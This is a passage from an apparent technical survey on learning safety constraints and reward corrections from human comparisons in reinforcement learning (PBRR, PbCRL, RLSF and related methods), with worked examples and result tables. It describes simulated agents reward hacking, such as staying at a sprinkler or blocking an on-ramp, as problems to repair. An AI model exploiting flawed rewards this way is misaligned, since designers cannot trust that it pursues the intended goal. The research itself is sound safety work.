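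They also propose a way to catch mistakes. They train several reward models on answers already checked by someone, and the program asks the person to look again if a new answer is far from the models' average prediction or if the models disagree. In a preliminary test, this easily caught clear oversights, but it could also question someone who honestly takes a stricter view of the road edge than the people who gave the checked answers.

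### Recovering safety from ordinary preferences

Lin and Brown, by contrast, do not ask people about safety. If people with different goals agree on what is unsafe, the common part of their preferences is a safety standard that can transfer to a new task whose reward ignores safety.

Their first result gives a condition for this agreement. Suppose that each clip has L steps, that a person's own goals raise or lower a clip's score by at most m per step, and that every unsafe step lowers it by K. The goals can then change the difference in score between two clips by at most 2Lm. If K is larger than 2Lm, everyone prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one, and with unlimited data a single reward model learns to score every safe clip above every unsafe one.

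The condition is hard to meet in practice. In Run, one of Lin and Brown's test tasks, m is 1 and clips last 64 steps, so K would have to exceed 128. They set K to 10, which the proof doesn't cover, because larger penalties made it harder for the agents to explore.

#### Why one reward model is not enough

A reward model trained on everyone's answers learns people's goals along with their sense of danger. In one version of Run, most people wanted the agent to stay still, and they supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward was higher for safe clips, but it was also too high for standing still. Adding it to the reward for a new task that requires speed would slow the agent down.

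Lin and Brown also prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the model ranks all clips exactly as that group does. The share needed depends on how far apart the disputed clips are in the group's ranking. With 100 clips, it is 66% if at least 50 others lie between every disputed pair, but rises to 99% if two disputed clips are next to each other.

#### Learning skills instead

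Their method learns ways of behaving, which they call skills, and lets the new task choose among them:

1. Each person supplies sets of 16 comparisons. Nobody records the person's goal.
2. A network, the encoder, reads a set and summarises the apparent goal in four numbers, the code. A reward model uses the code to predict that person's answers, so different goals get different codes.
3. A second network learns how to act for each code. In one version, it trains on the learned reward. In the other, it learns directly from the comparisons by making actions in preferred clips more likely.
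4. For a new task, a higher-level policy picks a code at every step, and the skill for that code picks the action. Only the higher-level policy trains on the task reward, with a penalty for choosing unusual codes.

If everyone rejects unsafe behaviour, every skill should avoid it, and so should any mixture of skills. Lin and Brown prove this for perfectly learned skills. For imperfect ones, they show that the expected number of violations is at most proportional to the worst skill's shortfall.

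They tested the method on six simulated tasks, including reaching a target while avoiding hazards and moving in a given direction below a speed limit. They computed the labels from each simulated person's goal and a shared safety penalty. In the averages below, a task reward of 1 matches a method that knows the true safety penalty, and an unsafe cost of 1 matches training on the task reward alone.

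| Method | Task reward | Unsafe cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from ordinary preferences, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills trained on learned rewards | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills trained directly on comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from comparisons on safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills removed nearly all of the unsafe behaviour even though no question about safety was asked. They also worked well when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, with average costs of 0.03 and 0.04.

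However, the last row shows that a simpler method achieved a higher reward and a slightly lower cost on average when people were asked about safety separately. The difference in safety was largest in the task with hazards to avoid, where the cost was 0.024 with separate safety comparisons and 0.166 or 0.069 with skills. The skills are therefore most useful when people have already given ordinary preferences for other tasks and can no longer be asked about safety.

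The method also needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 5,000 sets of 16 comparisons for each of two to four goals, or at least 160,000 comparisons. At DROPJ's rate of about seven seconds per answer, these would take a person more than 300 hours. Safety got worse while the task reward changed little, both with fewer sets and when some of the answers were randomly reversed. A designer who watches only the task reward could easily miss the drop in safety.

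Smaller sets made safety worse even when the total number of comparisons stayed the same. Lin and Brown trace this to pairs in which both clips are unsafe. If a set contains few comparisons, the less unsafe clip of such a pair may never lose to a safe one, so the model treats it as behaviour the person wants. DROPJ avoids this by labelling both clips unsafe.

### When people disagree about what is safe

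The skills method depends on a shared standard, so Lin and Brown consider what happens if people agree on what counts as a cost but differ in how much they tolerate. The only limit they all share is then the most permissive one. For example, if three people would accept at most zero, one and five steps on the grass per run, the shared limit is five.

Even that limit can fail when the higher-level policy switches between skills. Lin and Brown give an example with two skills and two steps. One skill has a cost of 1 at the first step and the other has a cost of 1 at the second, so each stays within a limit of 1. A policy that uses the first skill and then the second has a total cost of 2. Keeping the same skill for longer reduces this problem but gives the policy fewer ways to do the task.

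People may also disagree on whether something is dangerous at all, as in the earlier example where 70% like a car that overtakes closely and 30% regard it as dangerous. The encoder cannot distinguish this dispute about safety from a difference in taste, so it may learn a skill for close overtaking. The higher-level policy trains only on the task reward, which would favour that skill if close overtaking saves time. The cautious 30% would then have no influence on how the car overtakes. With safety labels, a designer would at least see that people disagree about the danger and could decide whose standard to follow.

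Lin and Brown acknowledge that a larger group is more likely to include people with inconsistent safety standards. Every simulated person in their main experiments had the same safety penalty, so the results don't show whether real people's preferences reflect a common standard that the method could recover.

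## Adding what comparisons teach to the task reward

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to keep the task reward and add a learned correction to it at every step:

total reward = task reward + correction

Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the sum of the task reward and the correction learned from comparisons. If the task reward is sound apart from safety, the correction should be close to zero on most steps and negative on unsafe ones, but its size is the hard part to get right.

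### How large the correction has to be

In the Car Racing example, clip A beats clip B only if the total penalty for each step on the grass is above 10. The task reward already contains a penalty of 1, so the correction has to add more than 9. The table shows what different corrections do to these clips and to two others, one from a fast car and one from a beginner:

| Extra penalty per step on grass | Clip A: 5 tiles, no grass | Clip B: 7 tiles, 2 steps on grass | Fast car: 12 tiles, 2 steps on grass | Beginner: 5 tiles, 3 steps on grass |
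|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 68 | 118 | 47 |
| 5 | 50 | 58 | 108 | 32 |
| 10 | 50 | 48 | 98 | 17 |
| 40 | 50 | −12 | 38 | −73 |

An extra penalty of 5 is too small to put clip A ahead of clip B, and at 10 the fast car is still far ahead. At 40, clip A comes first, but the beginner scores far below the 0 that a parked car gets. No fixed penalty avoids both problems here, because the fast car falls below clip A only when the penalty is above 34, and the beginner scores worse than a parked car at any penalty of 16 or more.

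Preferring clip A to clip B shows only that the extra penalty should be above 9. An upper bound has to come from choosing a clip with grass in it over one without, so someone who rejects every clip with grass never provides one. Suppose the same person compares clip A with a clip in which the car covers 12 tiles and spends one step on the grass, and prefers the clip with grass. That clip scores 119 minus the extra penalty, so the penalty must be below 69.

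The comparison also doesn't determine which rewards to change. Clip B starts 18 points ahead. Training can put clip A ahead by taking more than 9 points off each step on the grass, or by adding a total of more than 18 points to the steps in clip A. Both fit the answer equally well, but the second teaches the car that slow driving is valuable in itself and leaves the reward for driving on the grass unchanged.

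### Choosing a weight or fitting the sum

A designer can build the sum by training a safety score on comparisons alone, multiplying it by a weight and adding it to the task reward. The designer has to find the weight by trial and error, because a score learned from comparisons has no fixed unit. If one training run gives a step on the grass a score of −2, the weight must exceed 4.5 to put clip A ahead. If another run gives it −0.5, the weight must exceed 18, even though both scores rank clips the same way, by time on the grass.

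The alternative is to put the sum of the task reward and the correction into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit only the correction. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) does this, and contrasts it with earlier work that treats the task reward and people's preferences as competing objectives with hand-tuned weights. Before any correction, the formula puts the chance that a person chooses clip A at about 1 in 66 million, because clip A's total is 18 points lower. An answer in favour of clip A therefore changes the correction a lot, and the fitted correction is in the same units as the task reward.

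This makes the units of the task reward matter more. If the designer had written 1 point per tile and −0.1 per step on the grass, the best way to drive would be the same. But the gap between the clips would be 1.8, the formula would give clip A a 14% chance of being preferred, and the same answer would change the learned reward less.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair, step by step

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first posted their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), in October 2025. Besides the task reward, it needs a reference policy, which can be a policy already in use, a set of hand-written rules or an imitation of a few demonstrations. PBRR works in rounds:

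1. Train a policy on the task reward plus the current correction. The correction starts at zero, so the first policy exploits whatever is wrong with the task reward.
2. Record k runs of this policy and k runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask for a comparison of every run in the first set with every run in the second, which makes k² comparisons.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers collected so far.
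5. Return to step 1.

Two runs of a policy that exploits the reward may both show the same fault, so comparing them reveals little about it. The reference policy can supply a run without the fault, which makes the fault visible by contrast.

To fit the correction, PBRR minimises a loss with three terms. Let G be the total correction over a run:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (average of G₁² + G₂² over pairs that the task reward ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average of G² for the preferred run over the remaining pairs)

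The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, calculated on the corrected reward. The second discourages corrections to the rewards of pairs that the task reward already ranks as people do. For example, if people prefer a clip with seven clean tiles to one with five, the task reward already ranks them the same way (70 against 50), so the second term discourages changing either total.

The third term applies to pairs like A and B, which the task reward ranks wrongly. It penalises only corrections to the preferred run. Lowering clip B by 20 points adds nothing to this term, while raising clip A by 20 adds 400λ₂. Lowering B by 10 and raising A by 10 adds 100λ₂. The penalty is smallest when all the points are taken off the rejected behaviour, which in this example means penalising driving on the grass and leaving the reward for slow driving unchanged.

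This design reflects a guess by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that the flawed rewards people write are mostly too generous to some behaviour and seldom too harsh. Lowering the score of a bad behaviour moves the agent on to whatever the task reward ranks next, which may well be good, whereas raising the score of the reference behaviour makes the agent start to copy the reference policy. In case the guess is wrong, PBRR divides both weights by the number of pairs that the task reward ranks correctly, so the two extra terms lose influence as such pairs accumulate.

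A constructed case shows how many comparisons this can save. An agent chooses once among n actions. The task reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second, and the reference policy takes a mediocre one. After one comparison shows that the bad action is worse than the mediocre one, the bad action's score drops and the agent switches to the best action. With randomly chosen pairs, it would take n/2 comparisons on average to get one that included the bad action.

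The method can also stop too early. Suppose the reference driver spends five steps per run on the grass and the trained car spends two. People prefer the trained car. If the corrected reward also ranks it higher, later comparisons with the same reference driver give little reason to correct the reward further, even if another policy could avoid the grass altogether. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar example, where PBRR ends with a policy that is better than the reference but not the best available.

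### The experiments

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks that other researchers had assembled to study reward hacking:

| Task | Flaw in the task reward | Behaviour it produces | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards the average speed of all vehicles | Self-driving cars block an on-ramp | Imitates a standard model of human driving | 361 |
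| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates strategies that governments used | 6,241 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | The agent stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

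The researchers simulated the answers instead of asking people. They drew each answer at random from the Bradley-Terry model, using the true reward, which the agent could not see. Each comparison was between whole runs of 100 to 300 steps instead of short clips, except in the insulin task, where runs last 5,760 steps and the researchers cut each one into three parts to save memory.

Replacing these labels with human ones would take a lot of work. The 361 comparisons come from only 38 runs, so a person could in principle answer them all by ranking the runs once. But misjudging one run could then cause up to 19 wrong answers, whereas errors in the simulated answers were independent. Judging a whole run of lockdown policy also takes much longer than the few seconds people spend on a short clip.

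The results are on a scale where 0 is the return of the reference policy and 1 is the return of an agent trained on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with these alternatives:

- learning the whole reward from comparisons, with some runs of the reference policy included
- training on the flawed task reward with a penalty for straying from the reference policy, and no comparisons
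- learning the whole reward from comparisons, with the same penalty
- the additive method of Cao and colleagues, with and without the penalty

After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative in three tasks and tied with learning the whole reward from comparisons in the fourth, traffic control. Its policies beat the reference policy in all four tasks, and no alternative finished ahead of it. These results are averages over three training runs. The researchers then ran each method that used comparisons six more times. PBRR was significantly better than each of the others at some point in every task except traffic control, and none was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun.

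The alternatives were also less stable, and more comparisons sometimes made them worse. In the first 1,800 comparisons of the tomato task, runs that passed through more tomato squares always won. From these, the method that learns the whole reward learned to reward every step on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one square and never watered the rest. A designer without access to the true reward would have trouble telling a good round from a bad one.

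Both parts of PBRR contributed. Replacing the three-term loss with the ordinary preference loss made returns lower and less stable in all four tasks. In the tomato task, the ordinary loss raised the score of the tomatoes that the reference policy had watered, and the agent kept returning to them without exploring the others. Adding the three-term loss to Cao's method brought it up to PBRR's efficiency only in traffic control. Of the two extra terms, the one that leaves correct pairs alone mattered more in the lockdown task, and the one that spares the preferred run mattered more in the insulin task. Removing either term did no harm in the other two tasks.

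Further tests examined how much PBRR depends on the reference policy and task reward it starts with. A reference policy with random settings worked about as well as the normal one, although anyone training a physical machine would hesitate to run it. PBRR also coped with task rewards that were too harsh. When the tomato reward punished the agent for visiting three of the tomatoes it should have watered, PBRR needed more comparisons but got close to the best return. It failed when the task reward was completely random. In the tomato task, results also got worse when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which lowers the chance of judging a pair correctly from 90% to 75%, for example.

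The most worrying result for safety comes from the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the finished reward, and these performed nearly as well as possible. But when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair, patients' health got worse, probably because the policies learned behaviour that no comparison had covered. The researchers recommend training for only as long as during the repair, but a designer could easily forget this limit.

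### What the theorems assume

Two sets of theorems support PBRR, each for a different version of it. The first set concerns cumulative regret, the total return lost over all rounds by not using the best policy from the start. This total provably grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so running four times as many rounds about halves the average loss per round.

The proof assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features, that the sizes of the weights and features have known limits, and that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also requires the algorithm to compare the two policies about which it is most uncertain whenever comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would provide too little information. Finding those two policies is infeasible in large tasks, so the researchers left this step out of their main experiments,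 and the bound does not cover the version tested there. They included the step in a separate check on three random environments with six states each, where the loss grew as slowly as predicted. Even there, they had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty, because otherwise the algorithm would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

The second set drops the extra step. It shows that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. This requires error-free answers, based on the quality of the agent's decisions, for every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and a corrected reward that agrees with every answer. The simulated answers in the experiments contained errors and were based on summed rewards, so they don't meet these conditions either.

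Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the return and not to accidents. If the true reward is 10 per tile and −11 per step on the grass, a policy that covers 100 more tiles than the reference and spends 50 more steps on the grass has a return 450 points higher (1,000 − 550).

### A bounded correction for robot arms

Cao and colleagues developed their additive method at about the same time, mainly so that robots would need fewer comparisons. They start from a rough reward, which they call a prior. It may be a reward inferred from demonstrations, a formula written by the language model GPT-5, or a designer's guess, such as a penalty for the distance between the robot's hand and an object. A network takes the situation, the action and the prior's value as input and produces a correction between −1 and 1. They train this network with the ordinary preference loss on pairs of 50-step clips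 from the agent's own runs, without a reference policy.

The bound keeps training steady, but it limits what the comparisons can change. The correction could not outweigh a prior much larger than 1, and a prior much smaller than 1 would hardly count, so Cao and colleagues scale down priors that vary too much. Suppose this turned the car's reward into 1 per tile and −0.1 per step on the grass. The correction could then raise the grass penalty to at most 1.1. That is enough to put clip A, with a score of 5, ahead of clip B, with 4.8. But the fast car with 12 tiles would still score 9.8. Putting it behind clip A would take a grass penalty of 3.5, which the bound rules out. The network could take points off the car's other steps, but that would penalise clean driving.

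In simulated tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door, the method learned faster than PEBBLE, the established method without a prior. Agents trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time in the two tasks where the researchers tried this, while agents trained on the corrected reward reached 100%. The method also needed fewer answers and tolerated more mistakes in them. With 10% of the answers reversed, an agent with a designer's prior pressed the button in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 16.0% for a method without a prior. With 15% reversed, the figures fell to 46.0% and 2.3%.

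The correction can even overcome a prior with the wrong sign, because the network takes the prior's value as an input and can learn that low values go with better behaviour. An agent that started with the opposite of a good prior still learned to press the button every time, although it learned more slowly than PEBBLE in a door-unlocking task.

Another option is to train a reward model on demonstrations and then adjust the same model to fit comparisons. This approach stalled at 20% success on the button task because the model almost stopped changing when the training objective switched. Keeping the prior fixed and learning only the correction avoids the switch.

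Five volunteers gave 400 answers for a window-opening task, and the method again did better than PEBBLE. To help with close cases, the screen showed each clip's total reward, information people would not have in a real application. On a physical robot arm, policies trained in simulation with simulated labels picked up a block and carried it to its target in 95% of attempts, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. None of these experiments measured unsafe behaviour, so they show only that a correction can save human effort.

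The method did poorly on the tasks used to test PBRR. In the tomato task, the first policy walked to the sprinkler and stayed there. Comparing its own runs taught it only to pass more tomatoes on the way, and it never explored the upper half of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the method works for robot arms because the prior already leads them towards the goal. Their version used a different training algorithm from the original, but their explanation fits the general problem that people cannot correct a reward with clips that all show the same mistake.

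### Whether enough task reward can buy harm

An objection to every method in this section is that when harm is a penalty added to the task reward, enough task reward can outweigh it. With a total penalty of 41 per step on the grass, a car that gains five tiles by cutting a corner for one step comes out 9 points ahead. A larger penalty takes more reward to outweigh, but any finite penalty can be outweighed.

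In experiments by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a reward for a two-legged walker that shows the problem with adding rewards together. It gives up to 1 point for walking speed plus up to 1 point for posture, so a walker that stands still gets half the maximum, and one that slides along the ground at the right speed would also get about half. The task's true reward multiplies posture by speed, so a fallen walker earns little however fast it slides.

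Multiplication stops speed from making up for bad posture within a step, but the agent still adds up its rewards over the run, so good steps can make up for a bad one. A learned correction can have the same effect within a step by cancelling the task reward on any step it identifies as unsafe, but it also lets good steps make up for bad ones.

A large enough penalty can outweigh anything an agent would gain by causing harm, but the agent may still gain by risking a small chance of harm, because it maximises its average return. If runs have a fixed length and the reward per step has a maximum, there is a limit to what a run can earn, and the penalty can be set above it. The DRQV2 agent in Car Racing averaged around 2,800 points, so with a penalty of 3,000, a single step on the grass would lose more than a typical run earns. But a 0.1% chance of that penalty lowers the average return by only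 3 points, while a shortcut that gains one tile adds 10.

Lin and Brown found that large penalties can also hinder learning, as did Rahtz and colleagues. Starting from a competent policy may help. In three of its four tasks, PBRR begins each round of training from the reference policy, so the agent already has some skill when the penalty takes effect.

Another reply is that people do accept some risk for some benefit, so adding the two rewards is right as long as risk and benefit are weighted correctly. The best evidence that a sum can work for safety comes from Lin and Brown's simulations, where adding a reward learned from comparisons on safety alone removed almost all unsafe behaviour and the agent still did the task well. PBRR's results are less informative because the simulated people judged runs by a true reward that was itself a sum over steps, so some additive correction was certain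 to match their wishes. A person who thinks that no amount of progress justifies hitting a pedestrian doesn't judge this way. For such a person, a designer would do better to state how much harm is acceptable and let the algorithm raise the penalty until the policy complies.

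## Using comparisons to set a safety limit

A designer who adds a penalty to the task reward has to decide how much progress an unsafe step is worth. With a cost limit, the designer decides only how much unsafe behaviour to accept, and the training algorithm works out the penalty. With the limit written as d, the aim is to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r is the task reward at each step, c is the cost, and E is the average over runs. When nobody can write the cost function, people's answers have to supply both the cost c and the limit d. Comparisons can rank runs by how dangerous they are, but whether the average cost stays under the limit also depends on how bad the worst runs are.

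### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to enforce a limit is with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty λ that changes during training. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It trains the policy for a while on the task reward minus λ times the cost.
2. It measures the policy's average total cost, subtracts the limit, multiplies the difference by a small step size and adds the result to λ. If λ would become negative, the algorithm sets it to zero.

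With a step size of 0.05, an average cost of 27 and a limit of 20, λ rises by 0.05 × (27 − 20), or 0.35. If the average cost then falls to 15, λ falls by 0.25.

In the Car Racing example, clip A scores 50 with no steps on the grass and clip B scores 68 with two. Suppose each step on the grass has a cost of 1, the limit is 0, and the agent can drive only like A or like B. With the multiplier λ, clip B's score becomes 68 − 2λ. The agent drives like B at first, and λ rises by 0.1 per round. After about 90 rounds λ passes 9, the agent switches to driving like A, and λ stops rising. The algorithm has found the smallest penalty that works, so the designer doesn't have to calculate it. But the car drove on the grass in every earlier round, so a multiplier doesn't prevent accidents during training.

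With a limit of 1, λ rises while the agent drives like B and falls while it drives like A. λ therefore stays near 9, and the agent keeps switching between the two. The cost averages 1 over many rounds, but about half of the policies in those rounds exceed the limit.

### Where the limit comes from

In 2023, Dai and colleagues posted Safe RLHF, an early version of this approach for language models. As Liu, Kline and Wei explain in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people compare the same pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also label responses as harmful or harmless. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, the answers about harm train a cost model, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two. If an agent already has a task reward, people need to answer only the questions about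 harm.

The harm labels are there because comparisons have no zero point. Li and colleagues treat a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run that is exactly at the limit and has a learned cost of 0. If C is the total learned cost of a run, the chance that a person labels it safe is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C))

A run with a learned cost of −2 has an 88% chance of a "safe" label, and a run with a cost of +2 has a 12% chance. Training on the labels pushes the costs of safe runs below zero and those of unsafe runs above it. The limit then becomes an average learned cost of zero, so nobody has to state d as a number. The scale of the learned cost no longer matters either, because doubling every cost doesn't change whether the average is above zero.

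However, each label describes a single run, while the limit applies to the average over all runs. Suppose people call a run unsafe when its true cost is above 20. If half of a policy's runs cost 5 and half cost 21, people label half of them unsafe, although the average of 13 is well within a limit of 20. A policy with very few unsafe runs can also exceed the limit if their costs are high enough, which is more dangerous.

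### Why the right order can give the wrong average

Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and one costs 130. The average is 22, which is above a limit of 20. A cost model might learn the correct cost for the nine mild runs but predict only 40 for the bad one. This model ranks every pair correctly and puts every run on the correct side of 20. But its average predicted cost is 13, so the policy appears safe and λ falls when it should rise.

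This error is likely because comparisons give little information about the size of large gaps. Once the model scores the bad run well above the others, raising its score from 40 to 130 barely reduces the training loss.

Li and colleagues argue that safety costs often have a heavy tail, meaning that many runs have mild costs and a few have very high ones. One unsafe event often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is probably still close to it and may hit it again. In a plot of 5,000 runs from a navigation task, the true costs had a heavy tail and their average was above the limit. The costs learned with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula were roughly symmetric, and their average was below the limit. Li and colleagues do not prove that comparisons always produce symmetric costs.

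### How PbCRL learns the cost

Li and colleagues designed Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL) to correct this underestimate. It trains a cost model on the sum of three losses and then trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier. The first loss is the usual comparison loss with the sign reversed.

#### The dead zone

The second loss uses the safety labels. For a safe run it is −ln P(safe), as in ordinary training. For an unsafe run, the model has to predict a cost above a margin δ, and a cost just above zero is no longer enough:

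loss for an unsafe run = ln(1 + exp(−(C − δ)))

Li and colleagues call the region between 0 and δ the dead zone. Raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the loss for an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1 from 0.31 to 0.69. The gradient that raises the run's cost also grows in magnitude, from 0.27 to 0.50.

They prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, the dead zone always gives unsafe runs a higher cost than the ordinary loss does. This makes the upper tail of the learned costs heavier, but not necessarily as heavy as the true one. The same reasoning shows that, in the setting of the proof, the cost of an unsafe run rises by less than δ. If one run in ten is unsafe and δ is 1, the average cost rises by less than 0.1.

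The ten runs above show how little a dead zone may help. After subtracting the limit of 20 and dividing by 10, the true costs are −1 for each of the nine mild runs and 11 for the bad one, for an average of 0.2. The model's costs are −1 for each mild run and 2 for the bad one, for an average of −0.7 across the ten runs. A dead zone of 1 would raise that average to −0.6 at most, so the policy would still appear safe. A dead zone also treats all unsafe runs alike, so it can't distinguish a run slightly over the limit from a disaster. It helps more when unsafe runs are common.

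#### The variance term

The third loss rewards the model for spreading out its costs. It is −ζ × (variance of the learned costs) / (entropy of the comparison labels), where the entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are and ζ is a small weight. The idea is that the policy gets little information about which behaviour to change if all runs have nearly the same cost.

Li and colleagues support this with an inequality showing that the cost's effect on the policy can't exceed a bound that grows with the variance. A higher bound allows a stronger effect but doesn't guarantee one. In their test on the navigation task Goal, leaving out the term hardly changed the final cost (18.4 without it, 18.5 with it) but lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7. Halfway through training, the cost was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with it. A weight ten times as large reduced the final return to 6.5.

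#### Training before and during practice

PbCRL does most of its learning of the cost function before policy training starts. Of its 20,000 queries, 18,000 use runs recorded in advance. The other 2,000 use runs of the new policy, because a better policy gets into situations that the old recordings don't contain. With the first 18,000 queries alone, the final policy's cost exceeded the limit on Goal (22.7, with a limit of 20) and on Push (37.5, with a limit of 35). The later queries reduced these costs to 18.5 and 34.9.

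PbCRL also adjusts the dead zone during this later stage by comparing the share of new runs that people label unsafe with the share whose learned cost is above zero. It enlarges the dead zone if the model predicts too few unsafe runs and shrinks it if the model predicts too many. This check counts unsafe runs but doesn't measure how bad they are. In the example with ten runs, both shares are 10%, so PbCRL would not change the dead zone, even though the model's average is 13 instead of 22.

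### Results on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning with cost limits. In Goal, a robot drives to a series of targets and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. In Push, it also has to move a box, and in Button, it has to press the right button while obstacles move. The other three tasks reward running fast but add a cost for every step above a speed limit.

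They compared four ways to get the cost. One agent knew the true cost. PbCRL learned it, as did an agent with an ordinary Bradley-Terry cost model adapted from Safe RLHF. The fourth agent used RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' method from 2024. Each cell shows the average return and then the average true cost over five training runs:

| Task (limit) | True cost known | PbCRL | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
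|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 |

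PbCRL's average cost stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while the ordinary model's exceeded it on five. On the sixth, Walker2d, the ordinary model also stayed within the limit and achieved a higher return than PbCRL. On Push, PbCRL's return was about a third lower than that of the agent that knew the true cost.

On Goal, training brought the ordinary model's average learned cost to 0.12, almost exactly at its limit of zero as intended, but the true cost was 27, so training had enforced the wrong limit. On Button, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's model (82% compared with 80%), but its policy exceeded the limit by 10.8. A designer choosing between the two cost models by accuracy would therefore have picked the less safe one.

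In a further test, Li and colleagues set the limit at 20 for all six tasks. PbCRL's costs ranged from 17.8 to 20.7, and the ordinary model's ranged from 20.4 to 28.2.

#### The size of the dead zone

The result depends on δ. These are the averages on Goal, where the limit is 20:

| Dead zone δ before the online adjustment | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 28.1 |
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 27.5 |
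| 1 | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 16.5 |

A designer who can't see the true cost would have trouble choosing between dead zones of 0.1 and 1, although only the larger value keeps the robot within the limit. A simpler remedy is to keep the ordinary model and set a stricter limit, but Li and colleagues point out that this also needs tuning for each task. They found that it lowered the cost but gave a worse balance of return and safety than PbCRL. The dead zone needs tuning too, but a value of 1 also worked on Push, and PbCRL can adjust it later from the labels.

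#### Where the answers came from

In the robot and driving tests, a program answered all the questions in place of people. It calculated each comparison from the true costs and each safety label from the true cost and the true limit. The 18,000 early queries were about runs of an agent that Li and colleagues had trained on the true cost, which nobody would have in a real application. Many of these runs were probably near the limit, where labels are most informative.

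Answers from real people would be much harder to collect. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured just under eight seconds per answer, and at that rate 20,000 answers would take about 44 hours. But their clips were 20 steps long, while runs in the navigation tasks last 1,000 steps. To label such a run correctly, a person would have to distinguish 20 collisions from 21.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that PbCRL assumes labels without errors or inconsistencies. They tested wrong labels, but measured only how far the learned costs were from the true ones, not how the resulting policies behaved. On Goal, the distance was 16.8 with correct labels, 36.8 with 10% of them wrong and 82.8 with 30% wrong. With 10% wrong, PbCRL's costs were almost as far off as the ordinary model's were with correct labels (42.7), and the ordinary model's policy was well over the limit.

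The distance doesn't fully explain which model stays within the limit, though. In a simulated driving task with a blocked road, it was nearly the same for PbCRL (5.9) and the ordinary model (6.0), but Li and colleagues report that PbCRL stayed within the limit and the ordinary model did not.

The only test of PbCRL with human answers used a small language model and the dataset from Safe RLHF. Another language model compared the responses with those of the starting model. PbCRL's responses won 82.1% of the harmlessness comparisons, while Safe RLHF's won 76.5%, and the two methods were close on helpfulness. But training for helpfulness alone already won 60.7% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the two goals partly coincide. This result is weak evidence about robots, because the goals conflict more when a robot can go faster by taking more risks.

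### RLSF: labels without comparisons

In Chirra and colleagues' paper, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback) learns from safety labels on segments of a run rather than from pairs, although Li and colleagues describe it as a Bradley-Terry method. RLSF assumes that the designer knows the limit and that every step is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. The total cost is then the number of unsafe steps, which fixes the zero point and the unit from the start.

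A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so the chance that it is safe is the product of the chances for its steps. For 500 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, this product is 0.7%. Early in training, when the model is still uncertain about every step, the product is practically zero and the training signal vanishes or explodes. RLSF avoids the product by giving each step its segment's label and learning to predict these labels.

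A safe step counts as unsafe if it appears mostly in unsafe segments, as in the earlier example of hard braking. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1.

All the errors therefore overestimate cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned total cost is never lower than the true total cost, so a policy that meets the limit on learned cost also meets it on true cost. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the feedback covers every situation and action. With a neural network in a large environment, the second condition holds only approximately.

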